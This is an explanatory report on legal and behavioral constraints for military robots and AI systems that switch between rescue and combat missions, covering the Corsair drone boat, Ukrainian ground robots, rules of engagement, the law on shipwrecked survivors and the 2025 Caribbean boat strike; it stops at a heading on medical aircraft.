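# Behavioral constraints for AI systems that switch between humanitarian and combat missions

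## Military systems that do both rescue and combat

Some military robots, drones and AI models save people on one mission and find or attack targets on another. Their behavioral constraints are rules that forbid an action, require it, or make it depend on a condition or a person's approval, such as "never open fire in this area" or "ask the operator before leaving the search zone." A system's mission mode, or mode, is the set of tasks, permissions and limits in force at a given time, such as those for rescue or combat. Knowledge about these rules comes from the law of war, military doctrine, the branch of computer science that proves what a program can and cannot do, and research on trained AI models, but few authors have combined these sources.

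Early examples were mostly speculative. *War and Peace* (Brown-Gaston and Arora, 2021), a survey of the ethics of military robots, listed machines suited to "both warlike and humanitarian purposes". One was Atlas, a 330-pound humanoid that Boston Dynamics built for a rescue contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, but it remained a research machine. Real cases came in 2026, at sea and on land.

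### The Corsair off Oman

On June 8, 2026, Washington time, a US Army Apache attack helicopter went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, during the American conflict with Iran. President Trump said Iran had shot it down. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026), an uncrewed Navy speedboat located the two aviators, they climbed on, and it carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, said the rescue took about two hours and both aviators were in stable condition.

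The boat was a Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed vessel made by the Texas company Saronic. The company says it can carry about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles and has a top speed of more than 35 knots. Task Force 59, the Navy unit in Bahrain that tests uncrewed craft and AI, had begun fielding Corsairs in the region in late March.

The Corsair was not intended for rescue. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, presents it in *Production Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary sUSV* as a way to detect, track and intercept fast, evasive vessels, with surveillance and cargo among its other uses. Most published pictures show it fitted for surveillance, with a camera turret on a mast, according to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*, though the exact configuration of the task force's boats is unclear. In AFP's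 *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the boat's role a "surprise" because drones of this kind do surveillance and do not necessarily carry rescue gear. CENTCOM's spokesman said the boat was chosen because it was the closest and quickest asset. Crews had practiced something similar, but not identical, in exercises.

It also helped that both aviators could get themselves aboard. Stars and Stripes (2026) noted that a robot with no medic has limited value to someone with severe injuries.

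Reports differ on whether a person or an AI steered the boat. AFP reported that military officials had told American media an operator piloted it remotely. *Apache Down in the Strait of Hormuz* (O'Shea, 2026) also describes a remote pilot, and adds that the boat locked on to the aviators' rescue beacon. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026) describes an AI-powered drone that found and rescued the pair autonomously. The remote-pilot account is better supported, because AFP's report traces back to officials, while the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary.

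The software may still have done part of the work, since Corsairs can spot and track objects automatically. TWZ thought this would have helped in the search, but nobody has published what the software did that night.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without a person directing it, and it makes most sense to assess it one function at a time. A boat can hold its own course while a person chooses the destination, or a person can steer while software identifies shapes on the camera feed. Saronic calls the Corsair an "autonomous surface vessel", but readers can infer very little from that label about what the boat does by itself on a particular mission. Brown-Gaston and Arora repeat an older definition of autonomous military robots as machines that act "without explicit human control over their movements". Whether a boat navigates by itself to a point its operator chose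 is probably less important than whether it decides by itself whom to approach or hit.

In the days after the rescue, Scott Savitz, an engineer at the research organization RAND, told AFP he was glad of the reminder that sea drones were "not only useful for one-way explosive attacks". On July 12, less than five weeks after the helicopter went down, three Corsairs carried out a one-way explosive attack on a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026).

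The Aviationist's *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (2026) gives some idea of what had changed. A Corsair can carry sensors or explosives, and Saronic called the boats in the strike a "military variant". The chain of command also changed, according to a defense official who said that CENTCOM had run the operation directly, without Task Force 59. The Aviationist describes the boats as approaching "independently", which could mean without a pilot or simply separately. Both missions used the same type of boat, but nobody has shown that any individual boat was used in both.

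The dual role was planned before the war. The Navy signed a $392 million contract for Corsairs in 2025, and gCaptain's coverage of the award listed roles from watching the sea to "kinetic" strike, meaning physical attack. The Navy plans to field hundreds and potentially thousands of them, according to Reuters' *What is the sea drone that rescued US helicopter crew?* (2026).

### Ukraine's ground robots

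Ukraine has far more practice. Its ground robots, mostly small, remote-controlled tracked or wheeled vehicles, completed more than 100,000 frontline missions between January 1 and August 20, 2026. In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) calculates that this averages about one sortie every three and a half minutes.

Few of these missions are combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. These figures may not hold for the whole army, although Bidochko found that Khartiia, another Ukrainian formation, also ranks logistics as its robots' main job. The brigade's robots moved 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the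 dead.

The armed missions are rarer. In July 2026, Ukraine's 123rd Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The robot carried a machine gun on a remotely operated mount with AI-assisted targeting, and it engaged targets. In March, a Bizon ground robot evacuated one casualty near Pokrovsk because commanders judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. It drove about 12 kilometers each way, over 12 hours. A small attack drone hit the robot, and it briefly lost contact with its operators, but the wounded soldier survived.

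Supplies going to the front and wounded people coming back have to cross the same last few kilometers, which encourages using the same vehicles for both jobs. Dedicated evacuation vehicles are also scarce. Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, put Ukraine's shortage of armored medical evacuation vehicles at 80 percent. A robot that has delivered ammunition and would otherwise return empty is an obvious candidate to carry a wounded person back.

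*Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that the 20th "K-2" Unmanned Systems Brigade usually used to haul ammunition and supplies. In September 2026, after a Russian drone struck a house, the brigade sent the robot to bring out the wounded civilians, and soldiers walked the entire route. This mixed use is legally awkward because a medical transport gets its special protection only if it is assigned exclusively to medical work, either permanently or for a set period.

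Evacuation has since extended to aerial drones. In October 2026 Ukraine released footage of a heavy-lift six-rotor drone pulling a wounded soldier out of an area full of hostile drones. Newdick (2026), in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*, described it as a possible world first. According to Bidochko, heavy drones already bring some forward positions almost all their food, water and ammunition, so this rescue vehicle, too, belongs to a class that supplies combat troops. The US Army was at an earlier stage. In May a unit based in Germany flew a test dummy strapped to a cargo drone, Stars and Stripes reported.

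### The same overlap in software

The overlap between rescue and combat is harder to see in software because software has no physical form. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit ran a competition called xView2 for models that assess building damage from satellite images. The competition used a dataset named xBD, which Gupta and colleagues described the same year. It contains more than 850,000 building outlines over some 45,000 square kilometers, with images from before and after natural disasters. Each building is graded on a four-step scale from "no damage" to "destroyed". Competing models first outlined every building in the earlier image, then graded each one by comparing it with the later image.

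Relief workers can use the resulting map to decide where to search first. Armed forces want a similar map for battle damage assessment, which means checking after an air strike whether the target is out of action or needs another attack. Nothing in the map limits it to either use. The xBD data cannot show whether a model trained on floods and wildfires would grade bomb damage accurately.

The Pentagon has moved tools in the opposite direction, from combat to relief. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which a successor office absorbed in 2022, chose humanitarian assistance and disaster relief as one of its first programs, and worked on tasks such as mapping the edge of a wildfire from aircraft video. Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that the program would draw on lessons and reusable tools from Project Maven, the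 Pentagon's effort to have software pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage for military intelligence. The transfer makes technical sense because a model that detects people returns a position in the image and a confidence score, which a rescue crew and a targeting cell can use for different purposes.

General-purpose language models are even more flexible, since a user can change the task by typing. In a hypothetical case, one model could sort hospitals' supply requests after an earthquake and, later that day, summarize intelligence reports about an enemy headquarters. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be the same for both jobs. Only its instructions and the data and tools it could access would differ. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each for such models, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google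 and xAI. The contracts covered national security work broadly, not rescue or targeting specifically.

### Equipment, orders and models

Moving a system between missions can mean changing the equipment it carries, its mission order, or its model and the instructions people give that model. Equipment includes camera masts, stretchers and warheads. The mission order is the formal statement of goals, constraints and end conditions that the system carries out. The model is the trained software that interprets images or text.

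Changes to a boat's payload, orders and AI model are worth separating because some are easier to see than others. An inspector on the dock can see a warhead. A new mission order doesn't change the boat's appearance, which makes it hard for outsiders, including enemy gunners, to judge what the boat is there to do. A retrained model may look unchanged even to the crew, but it can behave differently in ways nobody asked for.

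| Case | Equipment | Mission order | Model or instructions | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair rescue, June 2026 | No reported change | New: recover two people | No reported change | Remote pilot; degree of automation unpublished |
| Corsair strike, July 2026 | Explosive payload, "military variant" | New: hit a fixed facility | Not public | CENTCOM ran the operation; steering on the approach not public |
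| Armed robot, Kinburn Spit | Machine gun on a remote mount | Combat | AI-assisted targeting | Remotely operated weapon |
| K-2 supply robot | Same vehicle, different load | New: bring out civilians | No reported change | Soldiers on foot along the route; remote driving is usual for such robots |
| Evacuation hexacopter | A person in place of cargo | New: lift out a casualty | No reported change | Remote piloting is usual for such drones |
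| Building-damage model | None | New use for the same map | Same model, or one retrained on war damage | Software grades the buildings; people decide what to do |
| Language model (invented example) | None | New task | New instructions, data and tools | Depends on which tools it can use |

In the Corsair rescue and the K-2 evacuation, apparently only the orders changed. This is the easiest kind of switch and takes minutes, so it is likely to be the most common. It also leaves everything else from the previous mission in place.

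In most of these cases, a person steered or at least supervised the vehicle, which makes the constraints easier to handle. A remote pilot knows that the day's job is a rescue, so most of the rules can stay in the pilot's orders and training, and the boat itself needs few. This arrangement depends on the radio link. The Bizon robot lost its link for a while on the way to or from a wounded man. According to TWZ, Saronic advertised in 2024 that a Corsair can "identify, track, follow, and intercept targets" even where communications fail. A boat without a link has only the rules loaded beforehand, so it matters a great deal whether those rules are for rescue or combat.

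### Where the rules come from

Two sets of rules apply to every wartime case in the table. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and how they must treat people who are not fighting or no longer can. It consists of treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions, and customary law. Rules of engagement (ROE) are a military authority's orders on when, where, how and against whom its forces may use force. A commander can tighten ROE from one day to the next but has no authority to set IHL aside.

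An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action, a definition close to the wording of the US Defense Department's directive on the subject. The rescue Corsair did not meet this definition because it had a pilot and no reported armament. The Corsairs at Bandar Abbas probably did not either, regardless of how they steered on the final stretch, because people had picked the maintenance facility as the target. The gun on the Kinburn robot is harder to classify. "AI-assisted targeting" might mean that software steadies the aim on a target the operator has marked, or that it proposes the target. Neither use would make the gun an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides to fire, but the two require quite different constraints.

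Taking the person out of the loop, even for the length of a radio blackout, makes switching between rescue and combat a design problem. People need to specify the rules for each mode precisely enough for a machine to follow, and verify before and during a mission that it follows them. They also need to keep the modes separate, so that permissions, data and learned behaviors from combat do not carry over into a rescue, or the reverse.

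## Which rules change with the mission and which do not

The Corsair that picked up two aviators in June 2026 and the Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas in July took part in the same armed conflict, so international humanitarian law applied to both missions. Their rules of engagement almost certainly differed, but militaries classify such rules for real operations and nobody has published these. Anyone who designs a system for both jobs needs to know which rules a commander can change and which apply regardless of orders.

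### How militaries write rules of engagement

Secrecy makes rules of engagement awkward to teach. Officers arrive at multinational courses knowing either very little about them or a classified national set that they may not discuss. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) therefore provides an unclassified menu of rules that any country can adapt. The US Naval War College later published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* with the same aim.

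ROE draw on law, government policy and the needs of the operation. Law sets the outer limit, and policy can restrict the ROE further. A government may, for instance, accept less incidental harm to civilians than IHL allows, or keep its soldiers out of police work. Operational needs include the threat and the available weapons, and commanders request changes to the ROE as these change.

Cole and colleagues explain that a government cannot legally authorize force that the law forbids, and that commanders may restrict the ROE they receive but may not let anyone exceed them. Permissions therefore cannot grow as they pass down the chain of command. If L is the set of uses of force that the law permits, G the set that the government permits and R the set in the ROE, then R ⊆ G ⊆ L. A new mission changes R and often G, but it changes L only if the legal situation has also changed, for example from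 peace to war.

The mission order states the task, such as "recover the two aviators," while the ROE state when force is allowed, such as "fire only at someone who attacks you or is about to." A mode contains both, so changing only the order from "strike" to "rescue" would leave the strike permissions in place.

The Sanremo menu lists rules in numbered series. Series 10 to 13 cover self-defense, the 20s cover force to accomplish a mission, the 30s cover targeting in armed conflict, and series 90 covers policing at sea. A planner picks the rules and fills in blanks such as ranges or weapon types. The planner can also mark a rule as "retained", meaning nobody may use it until a named commander approves. For an earthquake mission, a planner would probably leave out the targeting series.

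Countries disagree about what commanders may do when the rules of engagement don't mention an action. Under the Sanremo approach, commanders must assume they have no authority for it, except in self-defense. Under the US standing rules of engagement, a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that applies mainly to operations abroad, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a specific measure restricts it. The companion standing rules for the use of force, which cover law enforcement and support to civil authorities, are restrictive, like the Sanremo approach. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* quotes their general principle that "force is to be used only as a last resort", and then only the minimum necessary.

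A human crew can radio for instructions, so the default mostly determines who has to ask. A machine without a radio link has to fall back on the default in every situation its programmers failed to foresee, which makes a permissive default much harder to defend.

Self-defense applies in peace and war. In the scheme that Cole and colleagues adopt, people and units may use force against a hostile act (an attack) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack), but only if peaceful alternatives are exhausted, unavailable, or judged insufficient. The force must also be proportional, which here means no more than is needed to stop the attack. In IHL, proportionality instead means that attacks are forbidden if their expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software that used one proportionality test for both self-defense and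 IHL would be wrong in at least one mode.

An uncrewed boat fits this scheme badly because it has no crew to defend. Shooting someone to save an empty boat looks more like protecting property, which the handbook treats in a separate series. American rules do allow deadly force to protect some property, such as assets vital to national security, but few relief boats would qualify. Once survivors are aboard, defending the boat means defending people, and the ordinary rules fit.

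### Three missions compared

Outside armed conflict, the use of force follows the law-enforcement model, which comes from human rights law. United Nations principles quoted by Just Security allow state agents to kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Whether force is lawful depends on the conduct of the person it is used against.

In an armed conflict, IHL's rules on the conduct of hostilities also allow attacks based on a person's status. Soldiers may attack a sleeping enemy soldier simply because that person is an enemy soldier. Whether they may attack a civilian still depends on conduct, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

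| | Disaster relief in peacetime | Relief inside an armed conflict | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on force | Human rights law, and the host country's law as far as any agreement with it provides | IHL for fighting, if the force belongs to a party to the conflict; human rights law for policing | IHL for fighting; human rights law for policing |
| Attack because of status | Never | Lawful for a party to the conflict, but relief ROE would normally withhold it; never for an outsider | Yes, against enemy fighters who are not hors de combat |
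| Self-defense | Against an attack or imminent attack, when nothing milder will do | The same, with narrower limits for medical units | The same, alongside the authority to attack |
| Rescue at sea | Duty to help anyone in distress | Duty to search for and collect casualties after an engagement; the peacetime duty may continue beside it | Same duties as in the middle column |

Mistakes are most likely in the middle column. For example, an earthquake might strike a country at war, and a foreign army already fighting there might send a robot to search collapsed houses. If the robot's camera picked up an enemy platoon resting nearby, IHL would let the army attack the platoon, but the relief ROE would not, so the robot should go on searching. If the army came from a country outside the war, no ROE could let it attack the platoon's members because of their status as soldiers, so two identical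 robots with identical orders could have different outer legal limits. If either robot were carrying food and a hungry crowd rushed it, its operators would be doing police work, guided by human rights law.

Humanitarian missions also vary in how dangerous they are. The Pentagon's doctrine on foreign humanitarian assistance, its term for relieving suffering outside the United States, classifies the settings for such missions as permissive, uncertain or hostile. The setting can change during a mission.

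A government cannot choose whichever set of rules it prefers. Political leaders normally tell their forces what kind of conflict they are in, but they base this on a legal analysis of the facts, as Cole and colleagues note. Violence between a state and an armed group counts as armed conflict only if it is intense enough and the group is organized enough to fight as a military force. In practice, troops act on their government's classification long before any court examines it.

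### Rules that hold in every mode

The most relevant common rules govern whom a system may attack and what its users owe to people who are out of the fight. The rule of distinction requires that attacks be directed only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians, for instance by checking a target again before firing. No one may attack people who are hors de combat, meaning those who have surrendered, been captured, or can no longer fight because of wounds, sickness or shipwreck. After the shooting, the parties must also search for and collect the wounded and shipwrecked.

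The same rules apply when the vehicle has no crew. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the Geneva Conventions, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones that the targeting rules are the same for drones and crewed aircraft.

IHL as such does not bind a peacetime relief mission. But peacetime law also forbids attacking civilians or helpless people, so designers can keep the common rules active on every mission without conflicting with local law. Those rules are not enough in peacetime, when the law forbids much more, including shooting an enemy's soldiers merely for being soldiers.

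The ban on attacking people hors de combat is hard for a machine to apply because their status can change within seconds. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), they keep this protection only as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* quotes a commentary on the Second Geneva Convention as saying that when few people and small vessels are involved, attackers can see when someone stops fighting and so have to watch for it. A system that fires more than once therefore has to check the target's status before each shot.

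People keep this protection even if they are fit enough to fight again later. Troops in the water during a landing on an enemy beach do not count as shipwrecked unless they are clearly in distress. Telling the two apart requires context as well as an image, and the image may be poor. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognize surrender, and that the cheap analog cameras on many small attack drones make it hard even for human operators to identify lawful targets.

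Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention (1949), which covers war at sea between states, requires the parties to act promptly after each engagement and "take all possible measures" to find and pick up the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. They must also protect them from ill-treatment, see that they get adequate care, and search for the dead. In conflicts with armed groups, Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions share, requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded and sick, and the Second Convention's version adds the shipwrecked.

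The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and other treaties impose a similar duty in peacetime. US Navy Regulations require commanding officers to go as fast as possible to people in danger of being lost at sea. According to Just Security, the Navy court-martialed the captain of the USS Dubuque for giving too little help to 80 Vietnamese refugees adrift in the South China Sea in 1988.

So the rescue rules must stay on in combat mode. During an attack, disabling the detector for people in the water would free computing power for finding enemy vessels, but the boat would lose the detector just when it is about to put people in the water. A rescue mode, however, can leave out the authority to attack without breaking any rule.

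### An uncrewed boat with no room for survivors

The duty is harder to apply when the vessel that sank the ship cannot carry survivors. In a hypothetical war between two states, an uncrewed boat about the size of a Corsair sinks an enemy patrol craft with a small missile, leaving ten sailors in the water. The boat has no cabin or medic, and its missile launcher takes up the deck. Even with its full 1,000-pound capacity free, a Corsair could carry perhaps five adults at 200 pounds each.

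The boat's limits do not end the duty, because Article 18 places the duty on the parties to the conflict, not on the vessel. The commander has to consider what the whole force could do, including a frigate or a helicopter an hour away. But the duty has limits. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, as quoted by Just Security, calls for all possible measures "consistent with the security of their forces".

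Exactly how far this goes is unclear. Opinio Juris' *The Sea is Still Cruel* (2017) finds the phrase especially difficult for submarine commanders, who may have to decide quickly and without a lawyer. The ICRC's 2017 commentary considers that willfully leaving survivors without help may amount to willful killing, one of the gravest war crimes. The ICRC's first commentary, from 1960, suggests that a warship that has to leave people behind should try to leave them lifeboats, food and water.

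Like a submarine, an uncrewed boat lacks space to take people aboard, but it can't cite danger to its crew, the submarine's strongest reason for leaving. Staying behind risks money and perhaps some secret equipment, which weigh less against ten lives than another crew would. Security can still be a reason to leave, because the commander may need the boat to shield a crewed ship nearby, and a boat that lingers with its radio on may draw fire onto the people it is marking.

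The measures possible for the boat itself could include:

- ceasing fire when the sailors abandon their vessel, and keeping its hull and propellers away from swimmers;
- counting the survivors and sending their position and drift to the commander;
- staying within sight of them until help arrives;
- calling for help on the distress frequency, if the commander permits it to transmit;
- releasing a raft, or trailing a line for people to hold.

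The commander could also send a ship, a helicopter, or a second uncrewed boat carrying rafts instead of weapons. Article 21 of the same convention lets the parties appeal to neutral merchant ships and yachts to take survivors aboard. The commander could also tell the enemy where its sailors are, which brings little military disadvantage once the fight is over. If every option is too dangerous at first, the commander should reconsider when the threat passes, since people can survive for many hours in warm water.

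A one-way attack boat makes this harder, because the explosion destroys the camera along with the boat. Something else, such as a drone overhead, has to look for survivors. A critic could say that a navy which sends only expendable boats, without support, has chosen to make rescue impossible. The navy could answer that Article 18 concerns what is possible after an engagement and does not specify what fleet to bring, and the wording favors this reading. Still, a commander who could easily have sent a raft along but chose not to would have a weak claim to have taken "all possible measures".

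If the boat loses its radio link, it can still detect the survivors but cannot receive instructions about them. The commander therefore has to specify in advance, in the mission order, whether the boat stays, for how long, and whether it may break radio silence. Omitting these instructions effectively means abandoning anyone in the water.

### The strike of September 2, 2025

In the best-known recent case, US forces struck a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025, killing nine of the 11 people aboard. The other two pulled themselves onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. People made every decision in this case, and they had about 40 minutes to make them.

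Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, consulted the command's top lawyer and ordered another strike, which came 41 minutes after the first by Just Security's count. Both men died, and two more missiles sank what was left of the boat. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reports that the lawyer had judged a follow-up strike lawful, according to a lawmaker who described a classified briefing. A US official familiar with Bradley's thinking said the admiral did not see the men's waving as a "two-arm surrender".

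Shipwrecked people are protected whether or not they surrender, so surrender was the wrong test, or at least not the only one. Someone clinging to a hull does not also have to raise both hands. A machine that checked only for raised arms would make the same mistake faster.

#### The official justification

The Trump administration says the United States is in a non-international armed conflict, meaning one with armed groups instead of a state, against drug cartels that it calls terrorist organizations. The Justice Department described the strikes as "consistent with the laws of armed conflict" in a statement quoted by The Intercept (2025). The department set out its reasoning in a secret memo dated September 5, 2025, three days after the strike. A later Justice Department memo, on the capture of Venezuela's president, indicates part of the legal theory. Just Security quotes its assertion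 that civilians may lose their protection by "assisting in war-sustaining activities" and points out that the memo cites no authority for this.

Officials gave several reasons for the second strike. *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched follow-up strike* (Mascaro, 2025) cites two people who said it was meant to sink the vessel. Bradley reportedly argued that the wreck still held cocaine, and that the men might have floated to safety and gone back to trafficking. The White House called the strike "self-defense", according to *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (Finley, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of the "fog of war" and said Bradley "made the right call".

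The campaign has defenders outside the government too. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* that traffickers intend harm because they want to create addicts. That argument might help to justify attacking a working drug boat, but it does little to justify killing two men on a capsized one.

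#### The critics and the dispute over which law applied

Many critics deny that there was an armed conflict. Michael Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman argue in Just Security that only the United States had used military means, and that cartels that sell drugs for profit are not organized to fight it. If so, human rights law applied, and it allowed deadly force only against a threat to life. The Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, argues in *Killing Spree* that the killings were extrajudicial executions, not war crimes, because there was no armed conflict.

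Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman also contest the official theory on its own terms, using a standard example about a civilian truck driver. A driver who delivers ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not, because the link to any particular attack is too remote. The truck in the second case is still a lawful target. The link to an attack is even more remote when someone is carrying cocaine to unknown future buyers.

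Other critics accept the government's premise for the sake of argument and still find the second strike unlawful. Executive Functions' *A Dishonorable Strike* calls the war theory unconvincing but "conceivable", and finds no conceivable justification for killing survivors. In reply to the cocaine argument, Just Security says that even an attack on a lawful object requires feasible precautions, and that US forces could have dropped a raft and let the men get clear. Any shipwrecked sailor might drift ashore and fight again, so an exception for survivors who might resume trafficking would eliminate the rule against killing the shipwrecked. After the Second World War, a military court rejected a German submarine commander's similar excuse that survivors of the steamship *Peleus* might signal to others.

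Self-defense is the weakest of the official reasons. It ordinarily requires an attack or an imminent threat of one, and destroying a wreck is a different aim. Early reports suggested that the survivors were in contact with other cartel boats, but members of Congress who later saw the video described two shirtless, unarmed men with no radio.

Whether there was an armed conflict matters a great deal for the legality of the first strike and much less for the second. If there was none, both strikes were unlawful, because nobody aboard was threatening a life. If there was one, the legality of the first strike depends on whether the crew counted as fighters or the boat as a military objective. The second strike was still unlawful unless the two men had done something hostile after the boat capsized, and no public evidence suggests that they had. The protection of shipwrecked people is a common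 rule because it applies whether or not there is an armed conflict.

The relabeling holds as much of a lesson for a system with several modes as the second strike does. American forces had treated smuggling at sea as a police matter for more than 40 years. They stopped and boarded boats, and they were often wrong. The Coast Guard found no drugs on 21 percent of the vessels it stopped off Venezuela between September 2024 and early October 2025, but a boarding party can let an innocent crew go. The new legal label put similar boats in the same waters under a combat mode, where the crew's supposed status was enough to justify a missile.

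#### Findings and lawsuits since

The official inquiries have not addressed the central legal question. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating whether the boat strikes had followed the military's six-phase targeting process, but Finley reports that the evaluation does not cover their legality. Two unnamed officials told Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, that an unreleased Pentagon report on civilian casualties counted no civilians among those killed in the 2025 boat strikes. That count presumably depends on the disputed theory that the crews were not civilians. Yet a senior Joint Staff officer had said in a classified briefing that some people on the September 2 boat may have been victims of human trafficking.

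Civil liberties lawyers have gone to court to get the Justice Department memo released (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*). In November 2026, 16 Ecuadorian fishers sued the US government over a different strike, in the eastern Pacific earlier that year, and over what they describe as abduction and torture afterward. Their complaint denies that any "actual armed conflict" exists (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Ecuadorian Fishers Who Survived ‘Manifestly Unlawful’ US Boat Strikes Sue Trump Admin*). It also alleges that US forces targeted the boat even though it had been cleared of wrongdoing (Walker, 2026, *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike, Alleged Subsequent Torture*).

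The campaign had killed more than 220 people by August 2026, and a strike on November 30 killed six more (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). The next day, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could end the strikes through the annual defense bill.

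## Legal protection for rescue and medical work, and the condition of exclusive use

A military machine can remain a lawful target while it is rescuing people. The Corsair was still a naval craft as it headed for the two aviators off Oman in June 2026, so Iranian forces could probably have attacked it lawfully. Attacking the aviators in the water would have been unlawful, because Article 12 of the Second Geneva Convention, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1949 Geneva Convention II* (1949), protects the shipwrecked and counts a forced landing at sea as shipwreck. Article 21 gives special protection to neutral ships and yachts that pick up survivors, but not to either side's warships.

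IHL gives medical units, medical transports and some rescue services extra legal protection, called specific protection. A rescue vehicle has this protection only if it belongs to one of these categories. Enemy forces may not attack such a vehicle or needlessly obstruct its work, and they must give a warning before treating its protection as lost. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, cautions that this protection is not absolute. Soldiers may search or reroute an ambulance. An attack on a nearby tank may also lawfully damage the ambulance if the expected harm is not excessive.

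### Exclusive assignment

Most of these categories depend on exclusive use. Article 8 of the first Additional Protocol (Protocol I) defines a medical transport as a vehicle that is "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and controlled by a competent authority of a party to the conflict. Medical transportation means carrying the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, medical or religious personnel, or medical equipment and supplies. The vehicle can be military or civilian, and can travel by land, water or air.

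Permanent medical transports are assigned exclusively to medical work for an indeterminate period. Temporary ones do exclusively medical work for limited periods, and must do so "during the whole of such periods". A robot that carries a stretcher with a box of ammunition underneath is therefore not a medical transport on that trip, even if 95 percent of its load is medical. In Gillard's similar example for buildings, a school that becomes an emergency hospital can no longer hold classes.

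The temporary category suits machines that switch missions, because Article 8 sets no minimum length for each period and no limit on the number of periods. An army could lawfully use the same truck as an ambulance on Monday and to carry shells on Tuesday, but the enemy would have to spare it only on Monday.

Gillard reads the control condition as applying when an authority assigns the vehicle and throughout its operation, so that someone can prevent improper use. For a military vehicle, the authority is the relevant branch of the armed forces. Gillard found no examples of how authorities had exercised this oversight during a conflict. Article 8 does not require a written record, but a commander who wants to rely on temporary status would be wise to log who assigned the machine, for what purpose, and for what period. Otherwise it would be hard to show that there had been a period of exclusive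 use.

### Which states the Protocol binds

Protocol I had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. So neither side in the war that led to the Corsair's two missions has accepted the Protocol as treaty law. Ukraine's robots, by contrast, operate in a war to which the Protocol fully applies, according to the ICRC's then president, as cited by Greenwood (2022), a civilian drone researcher writing on the ICRC's blog in a personal capacity.

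States outside the Protocol are still bound by the 1949 Conventions and by customary law. Gillard reports general agreement that the Protocol's definition of medical transports reflects customary law and also applies in conflicts with armed groups. Not every detailed rule in the Protocol is customary, however, and the older rule on aircraft is much stricter. Article 39 of the Second Convention protects medical aircraft only while they fly at heights and times, and on routes, that the parties have specifically agreed. Under treaty law, an American medical drone off the Iranian coast would therefore need Iran's agreement to its flight plan to be protected.

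### Hospital ships and rescue craft

The rules at sea allow little switching between medical and military use. Article 22 of the Second Geneva Convention protects military hospital ships that a state has built or equipped "specially and solely" to help the wounded, sick and shipwrecked. The state has to give the other side the ship's name and description ten days before using it. In Article 30, states undertake not to use these ships for any military purpose. Article 33 is stricter for merchant ships, because a state that converts one into a hospital ship cannot use it for anything else until hostilities end.

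Improvised rescues like the one off Oman, where commanders sent whichever boat was closest, cannot meet the requirement of ten days' notice. Article 27 protects small craft that a state or a recognized lifeboat institution uses for coastal rescue, but it requires the same notice and applies only "so far as operational requirements permit".

Protocol I is more flexible. It drops the notice requirement for small coastal rescue craft. Article 23 protects other medical ships and craft in the same way as mobile medical units and makes advance notice optional. An uncrewed boat on a temporary medical assignment would fit most easily under Article 23, though only in a war between states that have joined the Protocol.

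### Medical aircraft

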